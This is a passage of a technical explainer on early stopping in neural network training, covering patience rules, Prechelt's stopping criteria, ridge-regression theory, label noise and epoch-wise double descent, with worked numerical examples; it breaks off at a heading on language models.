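# Early stopping in neural network training, and when the loss is a poor guide to quality

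## What training loss, validation loss and early stopping are

Early stopping means ending a neural network's training before it would otherwise finish. A practitioner trains the network in small steps and checks it at intervals on data not used for fitting. When results on those data get worse while the fit to the training data still improves, the practitioner stops training or goes back to an earlier saved version. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists early stopping under regularization, the family of methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

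Early stopping usually monitors a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. A loss is convenient because training already uses one. But people want a classifier to be right, a game-playing program to win and a protein-design model to propose proteins that fold, and the loss may be only loosely correlated with these results. Much of the disagreement about early stopping comes from this difference between what the loss measures and what people want.

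### How gradient descent fits a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as one probability for "cat" and another for "dog". Training is the search for weights that give good outputs on a set of examples with known answers. It works by minimising a function called the training objective, whose value on the training data is the training loss.

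Gradient descent carries out the search. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains it with a landscape in the dark. Suppose the network had only two weights, and let them be the coordinates on a map, with the training loss as the height of the ground. To find low ground without seeing it, put down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. Real networks have far more than two weights, but the rule for each of them is the same. With J for the training loss and θᵢ for a weight, one step is

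θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

The derivative is the slope of the loss in the direction of that weight, and the minus sign moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate ε sets the length of the step. To a first approximation, a step lowers the loss by ε times the sum of the squared slopes, so a short enough step reduces the loss unless every slope is zero. The approximation fails for long steps, and the loss may rise. According to Google, too low a learning rate makes training slow, while too high a rate often keeps it from converging.

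Computing the slopes over the whole training set at every step would take a lot of computation, so practitioners usually estimate them from a small random batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch consists of 20 updates to the weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training, often the end of an epoch. A run of 100 epochs can therefore produce 100 checkpoints, each a network with the same architecture but different weights, and somebody has to decide which one to use.

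### Training, validation and test data

The checkpoint with the lowest training loss is often a bad choice. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls optimisation "merely a means to an end", the end being accurate predictions on new examples. A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Hanada's simplest illustration is a polynomial of degree K − 1, which can pass exactly through K data points, including their random scatter, and then swing wildly outside the region where the points lie.

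The same thing happens with photographs. Suppose a training set contains a few white dogs and, by accident, no white cats. A network can overfit by adopting the pattern "white means dog", which reduces its training loss slightly but makes it get white cats wrong. Hanada adds that the network tends to learn the essential features of cats and dogs first, because they reduce the loss a great deal, and the accidental patterns later, because they reduce it only a little. There should therefore be a good moment to stop after the first and before the second.

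To find that moment, practitioners divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit the weights to the training set and use the validation set to choose between checkpoints, and also between learning rates or architectures. They use the test set only after making all these choices, to estimate how well the chosen network will do on new data.

A test set is needed as well as a validation set because choosing a checkpoint is itself a mild kind of fitting. The best of 100 checkpoints on a validation set probably owes some of its score to luck with those examples, so the score is likely to overstate how well it would do on new ones. For this reason, Hanada describes choosing an architecture by its test performance as a common mistake. There is no fixed proportion for the split. In *Early Stopping*, an experimental study from the 1990s, Prechelt used half of the examples for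 training and a quarter each for validation and testing.

### The objective, the validation measure and the target

"The loss went up" is an ambiguous report, since it leaves open which loss, on which data, and whether anybody wanted it low in the first place. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, keep apart three quantities that practitioners often run together:

- The training objective drives the updates to the weights.
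- The validation measure is a number computed on the validation set, and it decides which checkpoint counts as better.
- The target metric is what the practitioner wants from the finished network, such as accuracy, playing strength or the share of usable designs.

Gradient descent cannot train a classifier directly on a target metric such as accuracy, the share of examples the classifier gets right. A tiny change to one weight almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so accuracy stays the same and its slope is zero nearly everywhere. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, which assigns each example a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class.

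Cross-entropy and accuracy measure different things. Suppose there are two classes and the network raises p, the probability it gives the correct class, from 0.6 to 0.9 on some photograph. The cross-entropy loss on that photograph falls from 0.51 to 0.11, but accuracy does not change because the answer was already right. If p instead rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss falls by only 0.04, but a wrong answer becomes right, so accuracy rises.

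The validation measure does not have to provide gradients, so it can be the training objective computed on validation data, some other loss, or the target metric itself. The first two are validation losses. In the seminar slides *Training Optimization I*, Mueck and Mohsen (2020) describe training that minimises a surrogate while the stopping rule uses the true underlying loss on the validation set. Software tends to steer users towards the validation loss. For example, the *EarlyStopping* routine in Keras, a widely used deep-learning library, monitors it by default. Apicella and colleagues observe that there is no standard for choosing the measure and that practitioners often rely on rules of thumb.

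### The patience rule

The simplest form of early stopping ends training the first time the validation loss rises. Real validation curves are too jagged for this rule to work well, because the weights move in finite steps, some of which suddenly make the network worse, and a limited validation set gives only an estimate of the error on new data. Most practitioners therefore set a patience, which is the number of epochs without improvement allowed before training ends. Prechelt compared 14 stopping criteria of other kinds, but patience is the common one today.

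1. Choose a validation measure, a patience T and a maximum number of epochs E.
2. After each epoch, compute the measure on the validation set.
3. If the value is strictly better than the best so far, save the weights as the new best checkpoint and set a counter to zero.
4. If it is not, add one to the counter. A tie counts as no improvement.
5. End training when the counter reaches T or when E epochs have passed.
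6. Return the best checkpoint saved, which is usually not the last one.

Apicella and colleagues state the condition formally. In terms of the validation loss L(t) after epoch t, training ends early at the first epoch t > T for which L(t − T) is no higher than any of the T losses that followed it. The network to keep is the one from epoch t − T. If T equals E, the maximum number of epochs, the rule never ends a run early.

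An invented run of 12 epochs shows what the choice of patience does. The last column is the counter from steps 3 and 4.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Epochs since best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 2 |
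| 10 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 11 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 5 |

The validation loss dips twice, to 0.60 at epoch 3 and to 0.54 at epoch 7. With a patience of 2, the counter reaches its limit at epoch 5, so training stops before the second dip and the practitioner keeps the checkpoint from epoch 3. With a patience of 5, the counter has only reached 3 when the loss hits a new low at epoch 7 and the counter resets. Training then runs until epoch 12, seven epochs longer than with a patience of 2, and the practitioner keeps the better checkpoint from epoch 7.

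With a patience of 3, training would have stopped one epoch too early. The validation loss falls from 0.66 to 0.61 at epoch 6, but the rule compares each value with the best so far, not the previous one, and 0.61 is still worse than the best value of 0.60.

Step 6 is easy to get wrong. Keras returns the weights from the last step of training unless the user sets an option to restore the best weights. Without that option, a patience of 5 in the invented run would give the network from epoch 12, with a validation loss of 0.70, and a patience of 2 would give the network from epoch 5, with a validation loss of 0.66. The longer patience would give the worse network even though it found the better checkpoint. Users also have to set the patience, because its default in Keras is 0.

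Many versions of the rule also require a minimum improvement, so that a trivial gain does not reset the counter. If the minimum were 0.07, the fall from 0.60 to 0.54 would not count. With a patience of 5, the run would end at epoch 8, and the practitioner would keep the checkpoint from epoch 3.

Real validation error curves can have many more than two dips. Prechelt published one, from a small network trained on a dataset about glass, with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205, where the validation error was only 1.1% lower than at epoch 45.

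### Two meanings of "local minimum"

The validation curve plots validation loss over time, with one value per epoch. The dips at epochs 3 and 7 are local minima of this curve, meaning that the validation loss at each is lower than at the epochs just before and after.

The phrase "local minimum" also has an older use in optimisation, where it describes the training loss as a function of the weights rather than of training time. It is a point from which the loss rises in every direction, and a network with a million weights has a million directions to check. Gradient descent can settle at such a point even if the loss is much lower elsewhere. Small batches offer some protection because each batch gives a slightly different loss function. A local minimum of the full training loss may not be a minimum of the loss on the next batch, and the weights can then move away from it.

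When a network's validation loss is at a minimum, its training loss may be far from one. In the invented run, the training loss falls at every epoch, including during both dips in the validation loss. Course notes from Duke University define early termination as stopping the descent when the validation loss bottoms out, rather than when the training loss reaches a minimum. Mueck and Mohsen add that training often halts while the surrogate loss still has large derivatives, meaning that its slope is still steep.

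Confusing a dip in the validation curve with a local minimum of the training loss leads to the wrong remedy. Increasing the patience lets training continue past the dip, but it does not move the weights out of a local minimum. That requires changing the updates, for instance with a different learning rate or noisier batches.

### Two senses of "design quality"

"Design quality" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the network's own architecture and training settings. In that sense, a loss helps to compare candidate designs. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work that ranked architectures by the training loss accumulated over partly finished runs, which avoids training every candidate to the end.

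The other sense concerns the designs a generative model produces. For a model that proposes new proteins, the loss is computed on known proteins, but the user wants to know whether the new ones would fold into the intended shape. A low loss might accompany good designs but does not guarantee them, so the only way to find out is to check the designs themselves.

Practitioners disagree about what to do when the validation loss starts to rise. Some stop training and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Others keep training and control overfitting by other means, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each update. Still others think loss is the wrong criterion altogether, and that practitioners should measure the quantity they want directly.

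## The case for stopping when validation error rises

The main argument for stopping at the validation minimum is that networks learn strong patterns first and noise later, as in the white-dog example. Ending training early therefore limits how complex a function the network can fit, with almost no extra computation or storage. A single run passes through every degree of complexity, whereas trying five strengths of weight decay takes five runs. The practitioner has to store only one spare copy of the weights.

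### Why strong patterns come first

Least-squares regression is simple enough for a proof. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and let the training loss be half the mean squared error. Plotted against the weights, this loss is a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Take the axes of the bowl as coordinates, with one weight wᵢ for each axis. The more the inputs vary along axis i, the larger the curvature λᵢ. Let ŵᵢ be the value of wᵢ at the bottom of the bowl, which is the least-squares solution.

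The slope of the loss along axis i is λᵢ(wᵢ − ŵᵢ), so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. If all weights start at zero, the weight after t steps is

wᵢ(t) = (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^t) · ŵᵢ

If ηλᵢ is between 0 and 1, the factor multiplying ŵᵢ rises from 0 towards 1, quickly along steep axes and slowly along shallow ones.

The least-squares solution is also least reliable on the shallow axes. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives a formula for the error of gradient descent at every moment of training. The formula implies that noise of variance σ² in the answers to n training examples eventually gives ŵᵢ a variance of σ²/(nλᵢ). An axis with a hundredth of the curvature has a hundred times the variance, so gradient descent reaches the noisiest weights last.

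Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.5. The true weights are (1, 0), but noise in the training data has moved the least-squares solution to (1, 1). The excess test error, which is the error on new data minus that of the true weights, is ½(w₁ − 1)² + 0.005·w₂². The excess training loss, which is the training loss minus its minimum, is ½(w₁ − 1)² + 0.005·(w₂ − 1)².

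| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Excess training loss | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.049 | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.0000002 | 0.005 |

By step 10, gradient descent has learned almost all of the real weight and only 5% of the spurious one. The next 990 steps lower the training loss further but increase the excess test error about 400-fold. Even so, the error at step 1,000 is only a hundredth of what it was at the start.

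The example is built to favour stopping, with the real pattern entirely on the steep axis and the noise entirely on the shallow one. If the true weights were (1, 1), the excess test error would equal the excess training loss, and stopping at step 10 would leave part of the real pattern unlearned. Early stopping relies on the assumption that what gradient descent learns late is mostly noise.

### The link to ridge regression

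Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, the same kind of penalty as weight decay in a neural network. It multiplies each least-squares weight by λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ is the penalty strength, so it also shrinks the weights on shallow axes most. If κ = 1/(ηt), ridge regression and gradient descent multiply the weights on very shallow axes by almost the same factor, about ηλᵢt. A smaller t means a larger κ, so stopping earlier acts like a stronger penalty.

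Ali and colleagues proved that when the ridge penalty κ is set to the inverse of training time, the expected squared error in the weights under gradient descent is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. They assumed infinitesimally small steps but made no assumptions about the inputs. If the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and both methods are tuned as well as possible, the average error of gradient descent is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

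The guarantee does not limit how much worse ridge can be than gradient descent. In the two-weight example, ten steps correspond to κ = 0.2, which gives ridge weights of 0.833 and 0.048. Ridge suppresses the spurious weight about as well as gradient descent does, but it also shrinks the real one by a sixth, so its excess test error is 0.014. The best possible κ, about 0.025, reduces that to 0.0007, which is still about 60 times the error of gradient descent at its best step.

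Another result of Ali and colleagues explains the gap. They showed that the weights after t steps exactly solve a penalised least-squares problem in which each axis has its own penalty, λᵢ/((1 − ηλᵢ)^−t − 1). After ten steps in the example, the penalty is 0.19 on the shallow axis and 0.001 on the steep one, whereas ridge must apply the same penalty to both.

In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared early stopping with ridge regression without assuming that the true weights point in a random direction. They proved that, for a broad class of linear regression problems, gradient descent stopped at the right time has an error at most a constant factor larger than ridge's. On some of these problems, ridge's error is larger by a power of the number of examples, even with the best possible penalty. They also constructed problems on which gradient descent,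 even when stopped at the best time, has a larger error by a similar factor than a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one example at a time. Early stopping is therefore a good substitute for a uniform penalty, but not the best available method on every problem.

These theorems apply to linear models, where the curvature of the loss stays constant throughout training. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights change, so the theorems give a reason to expect early stopping to help but do not prove that it will.

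### Prechelt's stopping criteria

A practitioner can't use any of this to decide when to stop, because the true weights are unknown and real validation curves are jagged. Prechelt compared three families of rules for deciding when a rise in validation error is serious. Let E_va(t) be the validation error after epoch t, E_opt(t) the lowest validation error so far, and E_tr(t) the training error.

- Generalisation loss is the percentage by which validation error exceeds its best value so far: GL(t) = 100 · (E_va(t)/E_opt(t) − 1). The rule GL₅ stops training once this exceeds 5%.
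- The second family divides generalisation loss by training progress. Over a strip of k epochs, progress is P_k(t) = 1000 · (mean of E_tr over the strip / minimum of E_tr over the strip − 1). The rule PQ₂ stops when GL(t)/P_k(t) exceeds 2. Prechelt's reasoning was that a network may still recover from a rise in validation error while its training error is falling fast.
- The third family counts successive rises and ignores their size. The rule UP₄ stops when validation error has risen at the end of four strips in a row.

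Prechelt used strips of five epochs. Every rule returned the weights with the lowest validation error. Training also ended after 3,000 epochs or if progress fell below 0.1.

The rules behave very differently on the invented 12-epoch run from the discussion of patience. Validation loss rises from 0.60 at epoch 3 to 0.64 at epoch 4, a generalisation loss of 6.7%, so GL₅ stops there and misses the lower minimum at epoch 7. At epoch 10 the generalisation loss is 13%, but the training loss is still falling so fast that P₅ is about 450. The ratio of generalisation loss to P₅ is therefore only 0.03, far below any threshold Prechelt tried. The UP rules do not stop training at epoch 10 either, because the validation loss is lower than at epoch 5.

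To compare the rules, Prechelt took 12 real datasets with between 214 and 7,200 examples, nine for classification and three for predicting numbers. He split each dataset randomly in three different ways and trained small networks with one or two hidden layers. He used 12 layouts, each with either linear or S-shaped output units, which gave 24 architectures, and did 1,296 runs in total. He applied all 14 rules to every run, so differences between rules could not come from differences between runs. The table gives average training time and test error relative to GL₂. The last column is the share of runs in which a rule reached the lowest validation error of any of the 14 rules.

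| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP₈ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, found that slower stopping rules gave roughly 4% less test error but took about four times as long to train. With the slowest rules, training ran more than twice as long as it took to reach the weights that were returned, and even with the fastest, about a fifth of the training time came after that point. He advised using a fast rule unless an improvement of about 4% is worth the extra time. For someone who plans several runs and will keep the best, he recommended a GL rule, because those rules have the best chance of finding the lowest minimum for the time they take.

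The experiment showed that, on small networks and small datasets, the choice of stopping rule has little effect on quality but a large effect on computing time. It compared stopping rules only with one another and included no networks trained to the end with weight decay, so it cannot show that stopping controls overfitting better than weight decay does.

### How much stopping gains, and how much data it costs

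A stopping rule needs validation data, and every example in the validation set is one fewer to train on. In the mid-1990s, Amari, Murata and colleagues argued in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* that when data is plentiful, losing those training examples does more harm than stopping early does good.

Amari and colleagues make a geometric argument. Near the end of training, the weights approach the fitted solution along a nearly straight line, and the argument treats every direction of approach as equally likely. In half of all cases, the weights approach from the side of the fitted solution farther from the true weights, so it is best to train to the end. In the other half, the weights pass closer to the true weights on the way, but only slightly, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles.

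With m weights and N examples, training to the end gives an expected excess error of about m/(2N). Perfectly timed stopping reduces it to (m − ½)/(2N), as if the network had half a weight fewer. For a network with 100 weights, that reduces the excess error by only half a percent, and no real stopping rule has perfect timing. Stopping early helps much more in the two-weight example, where the last 990 steps run along the shallow axis. The noise lies along that axis, so stopping early avoids nearly all of it.

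With a finite validation set, training may stop too early or too late. In *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, Dodier fixed one training set of 20 examples and drew 1,000 validation sets of the same size. The validation error rose from the first step with 288 of them, so training would have stopped immediately, and it never rose with 11. The other 701 gave stopping points scattered along the training path. Dodier also showed that the most probable stopping point is the right one whatever the size of the validation set, and that a larger set only narrows the scatter around it.

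Holding out more examples improves the timing of the stop but leaves fewer for training. Amari and colleagues calculated that when the number of weights, m, is large, the best share to hold out is 1/√(2m), which is about 7% for 100 weights and would be 0.07% for a million. Even with the best split, the excess error is about 1 + √(2/m) times what it would be after training to the end on all the data, or 14% more for 100 weights.

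The theory assumes far more examples than weights. Amari and colleagues tested it by simulation, using a classifier with 108 weights and labels from a second network of the same kind. Above about 30 examples per weight, training to the end on all the data gave the best results, as predicted. Below that, early stopping improved results considerably, and the formula still gave a good estimate of how much data to hold out.

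This boundary is the best reply to their objection, because a network with a million weights would need 30 million examples to cross it, and many practitioners have only thousands. For example, Jensen and Koopman (2026), in *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, predicted daily cloud cover around the Mediterranean from 5,370 days of data at each location. They used a patience of 50 updates and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. In their simulations, early stopping made validation loss largely insensitive to the architecture as long as the network was flexible enough, so they could skip an architecture search that they considered too much computation. They did not compare early stopping with training to the end, so their results are better evidence that it is convenient than that it improves accuracy.

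Work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also finds that stopping is more urgent when there is less data. These models can memorise their training images and reproduce them. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that a model begins to generate good new samples at one point in training and begins to memorise at a later one. The interval between the two grows with the training set. Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently reached the same conclusion. According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), both groups found that the number of training steps before memorisation begins is proportional to the number of training examples, so ten times the data allows about ten times as many steps. On a very large dataset, training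 may end long before memorisation begins, even if nobody monitors validation error.

### Stopping without a validation set

Someone with 200 examples may not want to lose 60 of them to a validation set. They can use the 60 to find a good stopping time, then add them to the training data and train again from scratch for about that long. Prechelt recommended this for real applications. It requires a second run, and the best stopping time may change with the larger training set.

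*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule that needs only the training data. The slope of the training loss with respect to a weight is an average over examples, some of which push the weight up while others push it down. If the average slope is small compared with the variation between examples, it could easily be due to which examples happened to be in the training set, and following it further would mean fitting noise.

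Let gₖ be the average slope for weight k, sₖ² the variance of that slope between examples, M the number of examples and D the number of weights. Training stops when

1 − (M/D) · Σₖ gₖ²/sₖ² > 0

An average over M examples has variance sₖ²/M, so if the true slope were zero, the ratio M·gₖ²/sₖ² would be about 1. The rule stops training when the mean of these ratios over all weights drops below 1, because the slopes are then no larger than chance would produce. With small batches, the batch size replaces M. Computing the variances adds about 25% to the computation in the backward pass, which calculates the slopes.

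The gradient rule did best where data were scarce. Mahsereci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples. When they held out 60 of them for validation, the validation loss fell throughout training and so never showed when to stop, although the test loss did have a minimum. The gradient rule, which used all 200 examples for training, stopped a little too soon, but its test loss was still lower than any reached by the classifier trained on 140. Most of the gain therefore came from the 60 extra examples rather than from better timing.

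The advantage shrank when there was plenty of data. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, a validation set of 10,000 images made it possible to stop training at almost exactly the right time. The gradient rule did as well or better in three runs with small batches. In a run that used the whole training set at every step, it stopped too early, with a test loss of 0.12 against 0.09.

The rule also assumes that the best network appears before training reaches the minimum of the training loss. When Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting weights from which overfitting could not occur, the rule still stopped training and left the model underfitted. Validation error would not have risen, so stopping based on it would have let training continue.

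### Early stopping against wrong labels

Many datasets contain mislabelled examples, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". Early stopping should help most with these, because a network can fit them only by memorising exceptions to the general pattern. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that networks tend to learn the consistent structure first and fit the wrong labels later. Test error can also rise late in training for other reasons, as in robust overfitting, where the error is measured on adversarially altered inputs.

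Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed an extreme case mathematically in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They studied a linear classifier with at least as many weights as examples, trained on labels with a constant amount of randomness. Such a classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Once it does, gradient descent can always reduce the training loss further by making all the weights larger, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Some predictions on new data will be wrong, and the loss on a confident mistake has no upper limit. They proved that the expected loss on new data goes to infinity if training never ends, whereas with a well-chosen stopping time the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, however,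 so the proof shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, found that in many typical settings, validation accuracy was enough to time the stop almost optimally, even when the validation labels had the same kind of errors as the training labels. The errors lower the measured accuracy of every checkpoint but need not change which one scores highest.

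*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) presents Label Wave, a method that decides when to stop without held-out data. It counts how many training examples change predicted class from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns the general pattern and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its predictions on other examples. After this point, more than half of the correctly labelled examples no longer had stable predictions over eight epochs. Label Wave averages the count over recent epochs and stops at the first minimum of this average, so it would miss any later improvement, such as the second fall in test error in epoch-wise double descent.

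Yuan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 40% of the training images random labels. An 18-layer network reached these test accuracies:

| How the stopping point was chosen | Ordinary cross-entropy | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of data held out | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| 10% held out | 79.9% | 89.0% |
| 20% held out | 78.9% | 88.4% |
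| 30% held out | 77.4% | 87.2% |
| Label Wave | 81.6% | 90.5% |

On data with wrong labels, changing the training objective helped far more than refining when to stop. Early-learning regularisation, which changes the objective to discourage the network from memorising wrong labels, raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The Label Wave stopping rule gained at most 1.3 points over holding out 5% of the data. A better stopping rule could have added little, since Label Wave already came within one point of the best checkpoint in nearly every setting that Yuan and colleagues tried.

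More recent evidence suggests that large networks may not need early stopping. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) followed image classifiers until they had memorised their noisy training labels. In the larger and deeper convolutional and residual networks, test performance hardly deteriorated during training and was best after the network had fitted every label, including the wrong ones, so early stopping brought no visible benefit. These results led to the hypothesis that large, deep image classifiers with competitive test performance do not benefit from early stopping, even when many labels are wrong. For shallow networks, however, theoretical work indicates that fitting the wrong labels eventually makes predictions worse.

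This is hard to reconcile with the clear rise in test error that Yuan and colleagues saw in an 18-layer residual network. The hypothesis covers only networks with competitive test performance, so differences in size or training settings may explain the conflict, but no experiment has settled the question. Until one does, wrong labels alone are a poor reason to stop training a large image classifier early. Training one network to the end and checking whether its validation error rises would be a better guide.

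## The case for training past the validation minimum

Stopping at the validation minimum makes sense if the loss would only get worse afterwards, and if no other remedy for overfitting would work better. Practitioners who keep training past it dispute both points. In some runs, validation error rises for a while and then falls again, ending below its first minimum. In others it keeps rising, but stronger regularisation produces a better network than even a well-timed stop. Most of the evidence for a second fall comes from image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. The evidence for regularisation is much stronger, and comes mainly from language models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text.

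### Why the error can fall twice

Epoch-wise double descent is the name for held-out error that falls, rises and falls again within one training run. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explained it with the same least-squares model of steep and shallow axes that supports early stopping. The earlier two-weight example kept the real pattern and the noise on separate axes, but usually every axis carries some of both. Axis i then adds this much to the excess test error after t steps:

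Uᵢ(t) = Sᵢ · (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t) + (σ²/n) · (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^t)²

As before, η is the learning rate, λᵢ the curvature, σ² the variance of the noise and n the number of examples. Sᵢ is the error that would come from ignoring the real pattern on that axis. The first term is the part of the pattern that gradient descent has yet to learn, and it shrinks. The second is the noise it has fitted so far, which grows towards σ²/n. Their sum is U-shaped, and the bottom of the U comes early on a steep axis and late on a shallow one. Adding up the axes gives the total excess error, to a good approximation if there are many more examples than weights. (These are full squared errors, not halved as in the earlier example.)

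Suppose two axes have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.1. On both axes, S is 2 and σ²/n is 1.

| Steps | Steep axis | Shallow axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 2.63 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 1.85 | 2.82 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

By step 10, gradient descent has learned most of the pattern on the steep axis and hardly any on the shallow one. It then fits the noise on the steep axis faster than it learns the pattern on the shallow axis, so the total rises until about step 40. After that, there is almost no noise left to fit on the steep axis, and the total follows the curve for the shallow axis down to 1.67.

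The total does not fall below its first minimum until about step 108, so early stopping would need a patience of nearly 100 steps to reach the second, lower minimum. Training can still run too long after that, because the total rises back to 2.00 once gradient descent has also fitted the noise on the shallow axis.

By step 1,100 the steep axis is long past its own minimum, and its contribution has risen from 0.67 at step 10 to 1.00. Cutting the learning rate on that axis by a factor of 100 makes both curves reach their minimum at step 1,100 and lowers the total there to 1.33. Heckel and Yilmaz proved that, within this model, aligning the minima gives the lowest error of any choice of learning rates and stopping time. The right rates depend on the true weights and the noise, so practitioners have to find them by trial.

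### Layers that learn at different speeds

In a neural network, whole layers can act like the two axes. Heckel and Yilmaz gave random labels to 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on them all. The network had four convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and a final layer that turns those patterns into a class. With one learning rate for all layers, the test error fell, rose and fell again. They measured how strongly the network's outputs respond to each layer's weights at the start of training, and found that the strongest responses were mostly to the final layer's weights. The final layer therefore learned much faster than the others.

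A smaller learning rate for the final layer removed the double descent and also lowered the minimum test error. Reducing the learning rate in the later half of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, also worked. The paper has no theorem for networks this complicated, but the result is what the two-curve explanation predicts. It is harder to reconcile with an earlier conjecture by Nakkiran and colleagues that double descent arises because longer training lets a network fit more examples, much as adding weights does.

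This result gives mixed support for training past the validation minimum. It confirms that a rise in error can be temporary. But once the layers learn at similar speeds, the error has a single minimum, and stopping there gives the best network. Someone who can adjust each layer's learning rate should treat a second descent as a sign that the rates are badly matched, and fix them before training for longer.

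### How much label noise it takes

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, estimated how often the problem arises in practice. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at four widths, with random labels on 0% to 10% of the training images, and averaged the test error over ten runs of each combination.

With clean labels, test error fell throughout training at every network width. The two narrower networks showed little or no double descent at any level of label noise. In the standard network and a wider one, a small hump in test error appeared once 2.5% of labels were wrong. It was at first no larger than the curve's ordinary fluctuations, but it grew with more label noise. With 2.5% to 5% of labels wrong (up to 7.5% for the wider network), test error fell lower after the hump than before it, so a simple stopping rule would have kept a worse checkpoint. At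 10%, the hump was large and the error never returned to its first minimum, so stopping at that minimum was right.

The invented example, where σ²/n is 1, has the same two thresholds. If σ²/n is below about 0.4, the gain from learning the shallow pattern always outweighs the harm from fitting noise on the steep axis, and the total falls steadily to a single minimum. If it is above about 2, fitting that noise does more harm than learning the whole shallow pattern can offset, so the first dip is the lower one. Stopping at the first dip gives a worse result only when σ²/n is between these thresholds.

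Stephenson and Lee attribute the double descent to features of the data that are slow to learn but informative and nearly free of noise. To test this, they removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 components that account for 90% of the variation between them. The double descent disappeared, and the test error rose, as it would if the missing detail was useful.

Stephenson and Lee also found a way to remove the double descent without doing harm. After ordinary training up to some epoch, they replaced the final layer's weights with the values those weights would eventually reach, calculated from a formula. This worked at every noise level they tried, up to 40%, and gave a lower test error than ordinary training whenever some labels were wrong. Heckel and Yilmaz instead slowed the final layer's learning. Both changes keep the final layer from going through its own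 rise in error while the other layers are still learning.

If the data is clean, double descent gives no reason to distrust a stopping rule, because there is no hump for the rule to stop at. There is also little reason to stop early, except to save computing time. But few practitioners know how clean their labels are. Stephenson and Lee avoided CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, because its labels are much more ambiguous. A dataset with 3% or 4% of its labels wrong would be in the range where simple stopping rules fail, and only a long run would reveal this.

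With 10% of labels wrong, a standard ResNet-18 did better at its first minimum than at the end of training, as it did in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. This also counts against the hypothesis that large image classifiers never need early stopping. The claim that the error will come back down therefore holds for wide networks with a few percent of wrong labels, but is unreliable outside that range.

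### Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

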